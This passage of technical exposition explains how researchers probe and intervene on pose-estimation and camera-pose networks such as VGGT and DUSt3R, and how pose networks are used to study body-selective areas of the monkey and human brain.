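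Park and Kwak (2018), in *3D Human Pose Estimation with Relational Networks*, built the relations into the design instead. They divided the joints into two arms, two legs, and the head and torso, and gave each of the ten pairs of groups its own small network. A final network estimates the pose from the average of their outputs. This reduced the average error by only 0.7 mm compared with an ordinary network, and each pair's output is a long list of numbers that nobody has interpreted. But the design makes it easier to test how the estimate for one body part depends on another. During some of the training, the program drops one group at random, so the network learns to work without it. A researcher can later drop the left arm and measure how the estimates for the other joints change, without giving the network a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

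The newest of these systems recalculates the relations between joints for each pose. The network in *DSR-Net* compares the activations of every pair of joints, keeps the four strongest connections for each joint, and converts them into weights. The strongest connections were among the leg joints in pictures of walking, among the shoulders, elbows and wrists in pictures of eating, and around the torso and hips in pictures of sitting.

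These patterns don't show that the connections improve the estimates, even though they look sensible. The average error was 39.16 mm with a fixed graph and slightly higher, 39.52 mm, with connections that varied with the pose. It fell to 38.54 mm only when the network also learned connections between video frames. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be partly due to chance. DSR-Net also has ordinary attention layers that can relate any joint to any other, and the displayed connections don't include those relations.

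### Moving the elbow and watching the wrist

To find out whether a wrist estimate depends on the elbow, a researcher has to change the elbow and see whether the wrist estimate moves. A written joint model predicts by how much. Suppose the image near the wrist puts it at $m_e$, with a typical error, or spread, of $\sigma_e$. The elbow's position suggests that the wrist is at $m_p$, with a spread of $\sigma_p$. With Gaussian terms, the pictorial-structure score for a wrist at $w$ is

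$$-\frac{(w-m_e)^2}{2\sigma_e^2} - \frac{(w-m_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best position:

$$\hat{w} = (1-k)\,m_e + k\,m_p, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_p^2}.$$

The elbow's weight is $k$. Suppose, for illustration, that $\sigma_p$ is 10 pixels. If the wrist is visible and $\sigma_e$ is 5 pixels, then $k = 25/125 = 0.2$. If the wrist is hidden and $\sigma_e$ rises to 30 pixels, then $k = 900/1000 = 0.9$. Moving the evidence for the elbow by 10 pixels should therefore move the estimate of a visible wrist by 2 pixels and that of a hidden wrist by 9 pixels.

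The researcher could redraw the thrower's elbow 10 pixels to one side in a photograph, leaving the area around her wrist unchanged, and then repeat this with an object in front of the wrist. Moving the whole forearm wouldn't work, because the wrist would move too. The test is easier with the network that Carreira and colleagues built, since the current elbow estimate is one of its inputs and she could shift that estimate without editing the picture. With a lifting network like PoseGraphNet, she would only have to change the elbow's two coordinates, though the output would be a 3D position.

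Other results would suggest other joint models:

| Visible wrist moves | Hidden wrist moves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 9 pixels | The network relies more on the elbow when the wrist is harder to see |
| 2 pixels | 2 pixels | It combines the two sources in fixed proportions |
| 10 pixels | 10 pixels | It places the wrist at a set offset from the elbow, whatever the image near the wrist shows |
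| 2 pixels | 0 pixels | It places hidden wrists in some other way, such as from the other arm or a typical pose |
| 0 pixels | 0 pixels | It doesn't use the elbow's position, or another joint makes up for the change |
| 0 pixels | 0 pixels at first, then a jump | It chooses between separate candidates for the wrist |

A single pair of measurements isn't enough, because almost any movement between 0 and 10 pixels fits the formula for some choice of spreads. The researcher would need to estimate the spreads separately, for example from the network's wrist errors with the elbow covered and from recorded poses. She could also blur the wrist gradually and check whether the estimate follows the formula's curve, which a fixed mixture would not. With $\sigma_p$ still at 10 pixels, the estimate should move by 5 pixels when $\sigma_e$ is 10 and by 8 when $\sigma_e$ is 20.

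Moving the elbow in different directions can show whether the network has learned to expect the wrist at a certain offset from the elbow or only at a certain distance. Suppose the forearm is 60 pixels long in the image and the wrist is hidden. If the network has learned an offset, moving the elbow 10 pixels in any direction should move the predicted wrist about 9 pixels the same way. If it has learned only a distance, moving the elbow 10 pixels along the line of the forearm should still move the wrist about 9 pixels. Moving the elbow 10 pixels sideways should move the wrist by less than a pixel, because the distance from the elbow to the old wrist position increases only from 60 to 60.8 pixels.

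The researcher would also need to make an equally large edit elsewhere in the picture as a control. Even a clear result would describe only the network's behaviour. To find which components carry the information from elbow to wrist, she would have to interfere with them directly, for instance by using attention knockout to block chosen attention links.

### When one joint lands on another

Some ordinary errors already give information about the joint model. Ronchi and Perona called confusions between left and right "inversions" and found them especially common in the lower body, where one leg often hides the other and little in the image distinguishes the two sides. He et al. extended the term to any case where a network places one joint on another joint of the same person. They counted an inversion if the estimate was within 5 pixels of the wrong joint and more than 5 pixels from the correct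 one.

In one heatmap network, Simple Baseline with a ResNet-50 backbone, about 16.7 per cent of the errors larger than 10 pixels were inversions. Many were what He and colleagues call child-as-parent inversions, which put a joint on its neighbour nearer the trunk, such as the left ankle on the left knee. The network takes the peak of each heatmap separately, so this last step can't prevent two joints from landing on the same spot. Whatever the earlier layers had learned about the length of a shin did not always prevent this either.

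He and colleagues then added a graph network that takes the estimated joints, connects them in an explicit skeleton and outputs corrected positions. Errors that placed a child joint on its parent fell by 68.6 per cent, and cases where the left ankle was placed on the left knee fell from 101 to 14. Errors in the opposite direction, such as placing an elbow on a wrist, fell by 49.5 per cent. But confusions between left and right rose by 12.2 per cent.

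A simple calculation suggests that a skeleton's bone lengths provide strong evidence against placing an ankle on the knee of the same leg, but almost none against confusing the left and right legs. Suppose the thigh and shin are each 80 pixels long in the image and the legs are 15 pixels apart. Putting the left ankle on the left knee shortens the shin from 80 pixels to 0. Putting the left knee on the right knee lengthens the thigh only from 80 to $\sqrt{80^2 + 15^2} \approx 81$ pixels. If the network swaps the whole left and right legs below the hips, all the bones still have nearly normal lengths.

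This explains why left-right confusions might persist, but not why they became more common. He and colleagues looked for a cause in their attribution maps. In the left-right inversions of the corrected network, a measure of how much the estimate drew on the area around the opposite joint rose from 4.26 to 4.30. They concluded that the added stage had made the estimates depend more on that joint. The change is very small, and the maps are hard to interpret for badly misplaced joints. A direct test would be to shift the estimate of the right knee before it enters the added stage and measure how far the estimate of the left knee moves.

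The improvement in child-as-parent inversions may also bring new errors. When someone kicks towards the camera, the ankle can appear on top of the knee. If the added stage has learned simply to keep the two apart, it should move a correctly placed ankle in such photographs, whereas if it has learned to use the rest of the pose, it should leave the ankle where it is.

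## Testing a proposed mechanism by intervention: networks that recover camera pose

A researcher who looks inside a camera-pose network knows in advance what she should find, because textbook geometry specifies exactly how the positions of matching points in two photographs depend on where the cameras stood. She can look for the textbook quantities inside the network, disable the parts that seem to produce them, and check whether the camera-pose estimates get worse. She wouldn't know in advance what to look for in a body-pose network, because nobody has a complete theory of how to get a body's pose from a photograph.

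The result also matters in practice, because the laws of projection hold for every scene, so a network that used them should work on pictures unlike its training data. The single-image networks that Sattler and colleagues tested did not work on such pictures. The networks below take two or more pictures at once.

### The geometry of two photographs

Suppose someone photographs a shop from two places. Let $X$ be the position of a window corner in the first camera's coordinates. In the second camera's coordinates the corner is at $RX + t$, where $R$ is the rotation between the cameras and $t$ the shift. A matrix $K$ for each camera contains its focal length and image centre, and converts directions into pixel positions. With pixel positions written as $x = (u, v, 1)$,

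$$\lambda_1 x_1 = K_1 X, \qquad \lambda_2 x_2 = K_2 (RX + t),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the corner's depths from the two cameras. The photographs don't record these depths. Eliminating $X$ gives

$$\lambda_2 K_2^{-1} x_2 = \lambda_1 R K_1^{-1} x_1 + t .$$

Now take the cross product of $t$ with both sides. The last term disappears, because $t \times t = 0$. Then take the dot product with $K_2^{-1}x_2$. The left side also becomes zero, because a cross product is at right angles to both of its factors. Dividing by $\lambda_1$ leaves

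$$x_2^{\top} F x_1 = 0, \qquad F = K_2^{-\top}\,[t]_\times R\, K_1^{-1},$$

where $[t]_\times$ is the matrix that performs the cross product with $t$. This is the epipolar constraint, and $F$ is the fundamental matrix. Both depths have dropped out, so the constraint links pixel positions directly to the cameras.

The window corner and the two cameras lie in one plane, which crosses the second photograph along a line. The first photograph doesn't show how far away the corner is, but $F$ gives the line on which it must appear in the second. If the photographer steps sideways without turning or zooming, that line is a row of pixels, and a corner in row 200 of the first photograph must be in row 200 of the second.

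Each pair of matching points gives one linear equation for the nine entries of $F$. The scale of $F$ doesn't matter, so eight pairs are usually enough to calculate it. If the focal lengths and image centres are known, $F$ then gives the rotation and the direction of the shift $t$, but not its length, because doubling $t$ only doubles $F$. Traditional programs rely on this geometry. They match distinctive points between pictures, discard matches that don't fit, and refine the cameras and the points together through repeated optimisation (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Review of Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction*).

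Real matches are never exact, so researchers need a measure of how badly a match violates the constraint. A common choice is the Sampson error:

$$d = \frac{(x_2^{\top} F x_1)^2}{(Fx_1)_1^2 + (Fx_1)_2^2 + (F^{\top}x_2)_1^2 + (F^{\top}x_2)_2^2}.$$

The error approximates the smallest total squared distance by which the two points would have to move to satisfy the constraint. In the sideways example, suppose the corner is in row 200 of the first picture and row 204 of the second. The numerator is $4^2 = 16$ and the denominator is 2, so the error is 8. This matches the smallest correction, which moves each point two rows, for a total squared distance of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. The square root, about 2.8 pixels, is easier to interpret.

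### Looking for the fundamental matrix in VGGT

In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Data Priors in VGGT*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) searched for $F$ inside a network. The first version, from December 2025, covered only VGGT, and a later revision added DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3. VGGT takes one to several hundred pictures and outputs the cameras, the depth of every pixel and a three-dimensional model of the scene. It cuts each picture into 1,369 patches and processes them in 24 layers. In every layer, the patches first exchange information within their own picture, then across all the pictures in a step called global attention. Each picture also has a camera token, an extra list of activations that belongs to no particular patch. The network estimates the camera from this token at the end.

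The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer to calculate the entries of $F$ from the camera tokens. Each probe was a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained to minimise the Sampson error on known matches. They started with computer-rendered objects such as beds, cars and chairs, for which they had the exact cameras and matches. They later added photographs of real scenes.

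In VGGT, the probes began to succeed around layer 12. Their error fell sharply at layers 13 and 14, then slightly more up to the last layer. The pattern was the same for kinds of object the probes had not been trained on.

VGGT's designers never trained it to output $F$, but they did train it to output the camera poses and focal lengths, which determine $F$ by the formula above. Any network that outputs these accurately must contain enough information to compute $F$ by its last layer, so its presence there is not very surprising. The more informative result is that this information appears quite suddenly, about halfway through the network.

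Bratulić and colleagues then looked for what happens just before this. For each patch in the first picture, they found the patch in the second picture that a given attention head attended to most, and checked whether both showed the same spot on the object. Several heads in layers 10 to 16 matched spots well. Heads in earlier layers were more likely to match patches of the same kind, such as one chair leg with a different chair leg. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) also describes VGGT's global attention as concentrated on relatively few pairs of patches, in patterns that resemble a table of matches.

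Matches come first and cameras second, as in a traditional program. Depth Anything 3 also has its strongest matching heads in the middle layers. In DUSt3R, both the matches and a fairly good $F$ are present almost as soon as the network begins to pass information between the two pictures.

### Switching off the matching heads

One thing can appear shortly before another without causing it, so Bratulić and colleagues tested whether the camera estimates depend on the matching heads. They used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention shares to zero and then runs the rest of the network as usual.

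They tried four versions of the intervention. The broadest switched off a whole head, and the next removed only its links to the other picture. The third removed the links from each patch to a five-by-five block of patches around its true match, and the narrowest removed only the link to the match itself. They then calculated $F$ from the network's own camera estimates, so the test didn't depend on a probe, and measured how much the Sampson error had risen.

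Switching off the heads that were best at matching in the middle layers of VGGT or Depth Anything 3 raised the error so much that the researchers describe it as complete failure. Switching off only four of VGGT's 384 global attention heads, all in one layer, caused substantial damage. Switching off heads in random early or late layers made no significant difference. In DUSt3R, knockouts in the early layers did the most harm, as expected from where its matches appear. The two broadest knockouts often left DUSt3R with no valid camera, so the reported errors, which cover only valid cases, understate the damage.

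This is strong evidence that the middle heads are necessary. Bratulić and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove they are necessary for matching, because the same heads may also do other things. The narrowest knockout addresses this best, since it removes only the links between true matches. It showed the same general trend but did less harm, and for some combinations of heads it may do hardly any. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to neighbouring patches, which still supply much of the information. That is plausible, since the patch next to a window corner moves between pictures in almost the same way as the corner.

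The comparison heads were in early and late layers, so the main result could come from switching off middle-layer heads rather than good matching heads specifically. Switching off equally many poor matchers in the same layer as the good ones would distinguish these explanations. Redirecting the links instead of removing them would be a still better test. The rendered pictures in this experiment had a 50 mm focal length and a 36 mm sensor, so the focal length is about 719 pixels at VGGT's input width of 518 pixels. A patch is 14 pixels high, so if a researcher made every matching head attend one patch too low in the second picture, the matches would fit a camera tilted by about $\arctan(14/719) \approx 1.1°$. If the later layers calculate the cameras from these matches, the estimated tilt should change by roughly this amount. A different change, or erratic estimates, would suggest that the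 heads contribute something else.

### How little the other layers matter

Researchers trying to speed up VGGT have run similar tests to find which calculations it can skip. *RegimeVGGT* (You, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the keys of all the patches in one layer at a time. The keys were still ones the network had produced, but each query now found its best match in the wrong place. Shuffling changed the output most in layers 11 to 18, and its effect on the estimated cameras was greatest around layer 15. The experiment measured how much the output changed, not whether it got worse, but it points to the same part of the network using a different kind of interference.

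When You and colleagues skipped global attention in the last six layers, the reconstructed surfaces remained good, but the estimated camera poses drifted further and further off over long image sequences. Knocking out a few late heads and testing on only two images wouldn't reveal this drift.

The early layers can also be necessary for a precise pose estimate even when they seem unimportant for a rough one. Sung, Kim and Lim (2026), in *GPA-VGGT*, compared VGGT with a faster variant that removes the exchange between pictures in early layers and reduces it in later ones. On one collection of photographs, a score that tolerates errors of up to 30° fell only from 91.7 to 90.7, but with a limit of 3°, it fell from 57.5 to 51.9. Part of that loss comes from the reduced exchange in later layers. However, they also found that without early exchange, the activations for different pictures drift in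 unrelated directions, and that a few shared summaries largely prevent this.

Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, ran the most extensive test, deleting every possible run of consecutive layers in turn. They could remove many early layers and a smaller number of late ones with little loss, but not the ones in between. The pattern was the same in two related networks, π³ and VGGT-Ω (a more accurate successor to VGGT from May 2026), so the middle layers are important in more than one trained model.

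### Estimates without visible matches

A method based purely on matches should fail when the matching points are hidden. Bratulić and colleagues tested this on VGGT by whiting out patches in one picture and their immediate neighbours. About half of the heads that had matched a covered patch still attended to the correct place. VGGT's Sampson error rose only slightly, whereas the error rose clearly for the eight-point calculation using matches from two standard programs, SIFT and SuperGlue.

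The researchers conclude that VGGT fills in the missing matches using learned priors, or expectations acquired from its training pictures. They suggest this ability may come from DINOv2, the network from which VGGT's first stage was developed, whose training included recovering masked parts of images. But a simpler process could produce the same result. If everything around the white square has moved 30 pixels to the right, whatever is behind it has probably moved about 30 pixels too, and a network could infer this without having learned what a chair looks like. Placing a small object with a different motion behind the square would distinguish between the two explanations.

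Other tests are clearer. Bratulić and colleagues arranged identical bottles or vases in a circle, so that a point on one object looked the same as a point on the next. With light from one side, the shadows showed which object was which, and VGGT did much better than the traditional methods. With symmetrical lighting, every method inevitably failed, because the pictures no longer showed which object was which. VGGT also failed more often when the researchers changed the light drastically in only one of the two pictures, for instance by lighting it from above or with neon colours, but it did well when they changed both pictures in the same way. A matching process that depends on appearance should have this weakness, since changing the light alters how a scene looks without altering its geometry.

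The strongest evidence for learned priors comes from pairs of photographs that don't overlap. Zhang, Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Extreme-View Geometry in 3D Foundation Models*, gave VGGT pairs that showed different parts of the same building or place. Such pairs have no matching points, so the epipolar constraint can't be used. VGGT still estimated the rotation to within 30° for nearly half the pairs. A random guess at the compass direction, given only that both cameras were upright, would be that close about one time in six. In some pairs, patches attended to the edge of the other picture nearest to them in space, or to a similar ornament on the other side of a gate.

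VGGT must therefore have some way of estimating rotation without matches, even if it is much less accurate. The knockouts show that it depends heavily on the middle heads when the pictures overlap, but "VGGT uses epipolar geometry" would be an incomplete description at best, because it would wrongly lead someone to expect no useful answer for pictures without overlap.

### How DUSt3R moves points into place

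DUSt3R takes two pictures and outputs, for every pixel in both, the 3D position of the point shown there, in the first camera's coordinates. Users have to calculate the camera pose from these points, because the network doesn't output it. An encoder first processes each picture separately, and its output goes to two decoders, one for each picture. Each decoder block has a self-attention layer, in which the patches of one picture exchange information; a cross-attention layer, in which they take in information from the other picture; and a small network that processes each patch by itself.

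Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding multi-view transformers*, trained a probe after each of these steps in a variant of DUSt3R. Each probe received the activations of one patch and was trained to predict the points in space that the patch showed. Drawn in sequence, the predictions show the second picture's points moving into position. For two overlapping views of a fire hydrant, the points had the right orientation after the first block, and later blocks adjusted their scale and position. For two views of similar chairs from nearly opposite sides, the points reached the right orientation only after several blocks.

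The layers appear to have different roles. Cross-attention moved the patches visible in both pictures towards their matches but left the others in place, which distorted the shape of the scene. Self-attention then moved the remaining patches and restored the shape. To measure this, Stary and colleagues rotated and shifted the second picture's points as a rigid whole to fit the true points as closely as possible, then recorded the remaining error. On average, the self-attention layers reduced this error by 94 per cent of its value at the start of the decoder, while cross-attention increased it by 11 per cent and the patch-by-patch networks by 7 per cent. If these contributions can be added together, the decoder removed about three quarters of the error.

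Stary and colleagues found that the matches improved through the decoder. In the best matching head of each layer, the share of matches correct to within 16 pixels, the width of one patch, rose from 40 per cent at the start to over 60 per cent after six blocks. In the picture of the chairs, early heads attended to any similar armrest and later ones to the right armrest. A traditional program usually fixes its list of candidate matches before it calculates any geometry. In DUSt3R, the matches and the geometry seem to improve together, which may be why it can recover from early errors.

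Stary and colleagues also asked whether DUSt3R calculates a single camera pose and applies it to all the points. If so, every patch would need to receive that pose. In the second decoder block, four of the twelve self-attention heads attended to the same few patches regardless of the query, so those patches were good candidates for carrying the pose. The researchers blocked attention to the five most prominent of these patches in those heads, and the points that the probe recovered hardly changed. They concluded that a global pose is not crucial for self-attention.

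This conclusion is much less secure than the findings about matching, because it rests on a knockout in one block, tested on one pair of pictures. In that pair, the fire hydrant's points already had the right orientation after the first block, so the second block had no rotation left to distribute. The chairs would have been a harder test. The pose could also reach the patches through other heads.

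### Comparing the two accounts

Both studies found attention heads that match corresponding points. In both, the matches first linked things of the same kind and later linked points at the same spot in space. The studies differ on how the network uses these matches. In VGGT, information about the cameras collects in a dedicated token, in the order that a traditional program would follow. In DUSt3R, each patch seems to move towards its match while the others follow, perhaps without the network calculating a pose.

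The designs of the two networks could explain this difference. VGGT has a camera token and its designers trained it on camera poses, whereas DUSt3R has neither a camera token nor a pose output. Bratulić and colleagues recovered $F$ from DUSt3R's activations, but this doesn't contradict Stary and colleagues. The points that DUSt3R assigns to the second picture determine where the second camera was, so a probe can find $F$ in the activations even if the network never uses it.

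How VGGT computes cameras from matches is unresolved for the same reason. It could use something equivalent to the epipolar constraint, which needs only the positions of the matches in the two pictures. Or it could estimate the depth of each point from a single picture, as DUSt3R's encoder evidently does for the first picture, and then find the rotation and shift that align the two sets of points. Both methods need matches, so both would fail in the knockout experiment, and both produce a pose from which a probe can recover $F$.

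Pictures with misleading depth could show whether a network relies on the epipolar constraint or on the apparent depth in each picture. Stage designers sometimes build a room with slanted walls that looks rectangular from one spot. Matches between two photographs of such a room still obey the epipolar constraint, so a network that relied on the constraint should place the cameras correctly, while one that relied on apparent depth should make errors predictable from the false shape. The knockouts establish that VGGT needs its matching heads, but until someone runs an experiment like this, the account of how it gets from matches to cameras is only a how-possibly explanation.

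### When the probe does the work

A probe can show that a quantity is computable from a network's activations, but not that the network computed it, because a sufficiently powerful probe could do the computation itself. If a layer stored only the positions of eight matching points, a large enough probe could learn something like the eight-point calculation and output an accurate $F$. A researcher might then credit the layer with the probe's result.

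In *RoMa-Ω*, Nordström, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained decoders of different sizes to find matches from the activations of either VGGT-Ω or DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. VGGT-Ω gave better results with every decoder, but its lead shrank as the decoders got larger. The researchers infer that a powerful decoder can partly make up for weaker activations. Comparing the networks only with the largest decoder would therefore have understated how much VGGT-Ω's own layers contribute.

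Very simple tests can mislead in the other direction, by missing information that a network contains. Nordström and colleagues also looked for matches by finding the most similar activations in the two pictures, which worked badly in the late layers of VGGT-Ω, π³ and Depth Anything 3. But a light probe, made up of a learned linear transformation followed by a small decoder, found matches very well in those same layers.

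Bratulić and colleagues used a small probe that received only the camera tokens, so it couldn't compare patches itself. A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, gave the same trend across layers with larger errors. Stopping the training after one pass through the data also gave the same trend, with much larger errors, but this check guards more against memorised training examples than against a probe that does its own geometry. The most persuasive control is in the main result, where the same kind of probe failed on VGGT's early layers and succeeded on later ones. The probe's own ability can't explain this difference, although a later layer might still hold quantities from which $F$ can be computed rather than $F$ itself.

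Stary and colleagues used five-layer probes because linear ones gave less clear results. As a safeguard, they showed each probe only one patch, so it could not compare patches or work out the relation between the pictures. Any sign that a patch had reached its correct place therefore had to be in that patch's activations already. Probes with more than five layers gave the same results. The restriction is sensible, but after several attention layers a patch's activations contain information from many other patches, and a five-layer probe could still combine it in ways that the network never does.

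Probing body-pose networks requires similar care. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to output the apparent length of the thrower's forearm. If the probe receives activations from the whole picture, it may locate the elbow and wrist and compute the distance between them itself. But if a linear probe can recover the length from activations at the wrist alone, the network has probably combined the information there.

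Even a perfect linear probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Showing this would require editing the representation of $F$ itself, as Stevens and colleagues edited single features. Bratulić and colleagues' knockouts come close, but they interfere only with the heads that precede $F$.

### Reading a wrong camera pose from the activations

VGGT outputs a confidence score for the depth of each pixel but not for its camera poses, so its output doesn't show when a pose is wrong. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, October 2026) tested whether wrong poses can be detected from the network's activations. The pair used 903 deliberately difficult pairs of pictures, such as an aerial view and a ground view of the same gate, on which people had marked matching points. They calculated $F$ from VGGT's estimated cameras and counted a picture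 pair as a failure if the marked points were typically more than 50 pixels from where the constraint put them. VGGT failed on 35 per cent of the pairs.

The researchers averaged the activations over each picture and trained a linear classifier to predict failure from them. They tested it only on categories of pictures that it had not seen in training. Given a random failed pair and a random successful pair, the classifier gave the failed one the higher score 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. VGGT's own confidence identified the failed pair 79.7 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained on everything VGGT outputs did so 77.7 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contain information about failure that does not reach the output.

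If someone using VGGT kept only the half of the pairs that the classifier rated least likely to fail, 3.8 per cent of those would be failures, compared with 12.4 per cent if they chose the half by VGGT's confidence.

The probe is simple enough that the worry about powerful probes is minor here. With shuffled labels its score fell to 51.6, so it wasn't exploiting a flaw in the test procedure. A more serious rival explanation is that it merely detects pairs with little overlap, which are harder. Ziliotto (2026), in *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*, had shown that VGGT's layers encode how much two views overlap. Srinivasan and Nordström therefore applied their probe, without retraining, to photographs of landmarks for which they knew the true overlap. Among pairs that barely overlapped, it still detected rotation errors above 15° with a score of 89.5, compared with 75.7 for the true overlap.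 There were only 20 such failures, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The classifier did not work on a collection of indoor scenes, where most failures were of another kind. The cameras were so close together that the pictures hardly determined the direction of the shift. For pose errors above 15°, nearly all of which were of this kind, the classifier scored 44.2, slightly worse than guessing, so anyone who relied on it indoors would be misled. A new classifier trained on those scenes scored 91.0. The activations thus contain signs of both kinds of failure, but along different directions in activation space.

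The failure signal becomes much stronger in roughly the same layers of VGGT where the matches form and $F$ becomes readable. A probe on the early layers scored only about 65, but the score rose from 69 after block 11 to 93 after block 15, possibly because these layers retain some trace of matches that no single pair of cameras could satisfy. The probe doesn't establish this, and Srinivasan and Nordström didn't change the activations in a way that could test it. A researcher could take an easy pair of images, knock out the matching heads one after another, and record both the failure score and the actual error. If the failure score comes from inconsistent matches, it should rise as the remaining matches begin to contradict one another. If it stays low while the camera estimates get worse, the classifier is probably responding to something else about difficult images.

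## Using a pose network to explain how brains see bodies

People and monkeys also recover poses from flat pictures, and neuroscientists use pose networks to study how. Some studies use the network as a measuring instrument that supplies joint positions, and researchers look for brain activity that varies with them. The network only has to be accurate for this purpose. Other studies treat the network as a hypothesis about the brain and compare its layers with brain areas. This hypothesis is right only if the network recovers poses in the same way the brain does.

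### Measuring poses to study neurons

Monkeys have several "body patches", areas of the temporal lobe that respond more strongly to bodies than to faces or objects. In *Keypoint-based modeling reveals fine-grained body pose tuning in superior temporal sulcus neurons*, Raman, Bognár and colleagues (2025) recorded from two monkeys, covering 285 neurons in a middle patch and 305 in an anterior patch, which processes images at a later stage. These totals count each small cluster of neurons as one.

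A deep-learning system had tracked the joints of moving monkeys in video. The researchers transferred 45 of these poses to a computer-drawn monkey and rendered each from 16 directions. They described each of the 720 images by the positions of 22 keypoints, or 44 coordinates. Principal component analysis reduced these to ten numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{10}$, each of which measures how far the skeleton departs from the average in one common way. The predicted response of a neuron, relative to its average, is then

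$$\hat{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \beta_k z_k ,$$

with weights $\beta_k$ fitted to that neuron. Since every step is linear, the researchers could convert the weights back into body parts:

$$t = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \beta_k\, p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the list of 44 numbers that defines the $k$-th way of varying. The two entries of $t$ for a keypoint show how the prediction changes as that keypoint moves sideways or vertically. If they were 3 and 4 for a hand, moving the hand one unit in the most effective direction would raise the predicted response by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. One neuron in the middle patch turned out to respond most strongly to a raised arm with a lowered tail.

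The image keypoints accounted for 41 per cent of the repeatable variation in the typical middle-patch neuron's responses in one monkey and 44 per cent in the other. In the anterior patch, they accounted for 18 and 24 per cent, which rose to 22 and 30 per cent when the model included depth. The brain must have inferred this depth, but Raman and colleagues leave open whether it used depth cues in the picture, the statistics of common poses or knowledge of how bodies are built. The neurons whose fit improved most with depth often preferred front or rear views, so they may only distinguish a chest from a back, rather than represent the depth of each limb.

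A model that gave all views of a pose the same coordinates did worse in both patches, which means few individual neurons respond to a pose regardless of viewpoint. However, a simple classifier that combined the neurons' responses could often identify the pose from any view. It was correct 71.7 per cent of the time with all the anterior neurons and 53.1 per cent with the middle patch, compared with 2.2 per cent for guessing.

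### Measuring poses to study human brain scans

Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose*, used everyday photographs instead of a rendered monkey. Their brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, an existing collection of scans of eight people looking at COCO pictures. They selected 4,450 pictures that showed one complete person, and each participant had seen some of these. COCO doesn't include depth, so the researchers ran a network that estimates the whole surface of the body in three dimensions, and took 19 joint positions from that estimate.

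They then used representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between pictures. The distance between the poses in pictures $i$ and $j$ is the average distance between matching joints:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19} \lVert J_{ik} - J_{jk} \rVert .$$

The distance between the brain's responses to the same two pictures is one minus the correlation between the activity patterns they produce in a small region. If pictures with similar poses also produce similar activity, the distances between poses correlate with the distances between brain responses.

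Many regions showed such a correlation. After statistically removing the effects of viewpoint, Zhu and colleagues found signs of three-dimensional pose in an area at the side and back of the brain and in the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region associated with perceiving actions. The evidence on depth was weaker. Seven of the eight people showed some sensitivity to depth beyond the two-dimensional pose, but no cluster was significant for the group. The two- and three-dimensional pose distances were correlated at 0.97, so the two-dimensional distances left only about $1 - 0.97^2 \approx 6$ per cent of the variation in the three-dimensional distances unexplained.

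The correlations with brain activity were also small. Raman and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.02 for view-independent pose in a body-selective area, and say that values this low are difficult to interpret. A correlation of that size accounts for about 0.04 per cent of the variation. It may be real and consistent across people, but we learn little from it about what the area mostly does.

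### Which errors in the instrument matter

Neither study required anyone to know how its pose network works, because only the joint positions enter the result. If people had measured the same positions by hand, the conclusions about the brain would be the same. Raman and colleagues corrected every pose manually. They also took the coordinates from the rendered monkey, so they knew exactly where its elbow was in each image. A tracking error in the original video could have made a pose slightly unnatural without making the coordinates wrong.

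Zhu and colleagues could not check the network's depth estimates, because it estimated poses in the same photographs that people saw, and nobody knew the true depths. The network had done well on standard tests, but those results validate it only for similar pictures. The COCO keypoints could show whether a wrist was in the wrong place in the image, but not whether it was at the wrong depth.

Random errors in the network's estimates would mostly weaken the correlations with brain activity, but systematic errors could be misleading. For example, if the network falls back on common postures when depth is ambiguous, its depth estimates partly repeat what the two-dimensional pose already implies. This could have contributed to the correlation of 0.97 and hidden a real sensitivity to depth in the brain.

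The network might also use the background. Surfers tend to crouch, so a network could estimate a deeper crouch when it detects waves. A brain area that responds to beaches would then appear to respond to pose. Even perfect measurements wouldn't remove this problem entirely, because crouching and beaches would still tend to occur together. Zhu and colleagues built a comparison model from the pictures' captions and found that it matched activity in many of the same regions as pose did. They didn't subtract its effect, on the grounds that captions describe poses too. The posterior superior temporal sulcus was not among the regions they listed for captions, which makes the pose result there harder to attribute to the scene.

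### The Body Inference Network

Yilmaz, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Multiarea processing in body patches of the primate inferotemporal cortex*, used a pose network as a hypothesis about how the brain sees bodies. Their Body Inference Network takes an image of a human or monkey body and estimates its three-dimensional shape, its posture and the viewpoint. They propose that the body patches do the same by "inverse graphics". A graphics program starts with a three-dimensional body, rotates it to the chosen view, works out which surfaces are visible and then colours the pixels. Inverse graphics would reverse these stages.

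Neuroscience News' *Inverse Graphics* describes a proposed sequence from the flat image, through a middle stage, to a body description that depends much less on viewpoint. The middle stage is what Marr called a 2.5D sketch, a description of the visible surfaces relative to the viewer. Yilmaz and colleagues found that the network's layers followed this sequence, although they had trained it to produce only the final three-dimensional description.

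The brain data came from single cells in the middle and anterior patches. As Yale Scientific's *What's In a Monkey's Mind?* explains, the monkeys looked passively at computer-generated monkeys with various body shapes, postures and viewpoints. The researchers showed the network the same images and compared it with the patches by representational similarity analysis. A small example with invented distances shows how this can match a layer to a patch:

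| Pair of images | Early layer | Late layer | Brain patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching, facing left; crouching, facing right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Crouching, facing left; standing, facing left | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Crouching, facing right; standing, facing left | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

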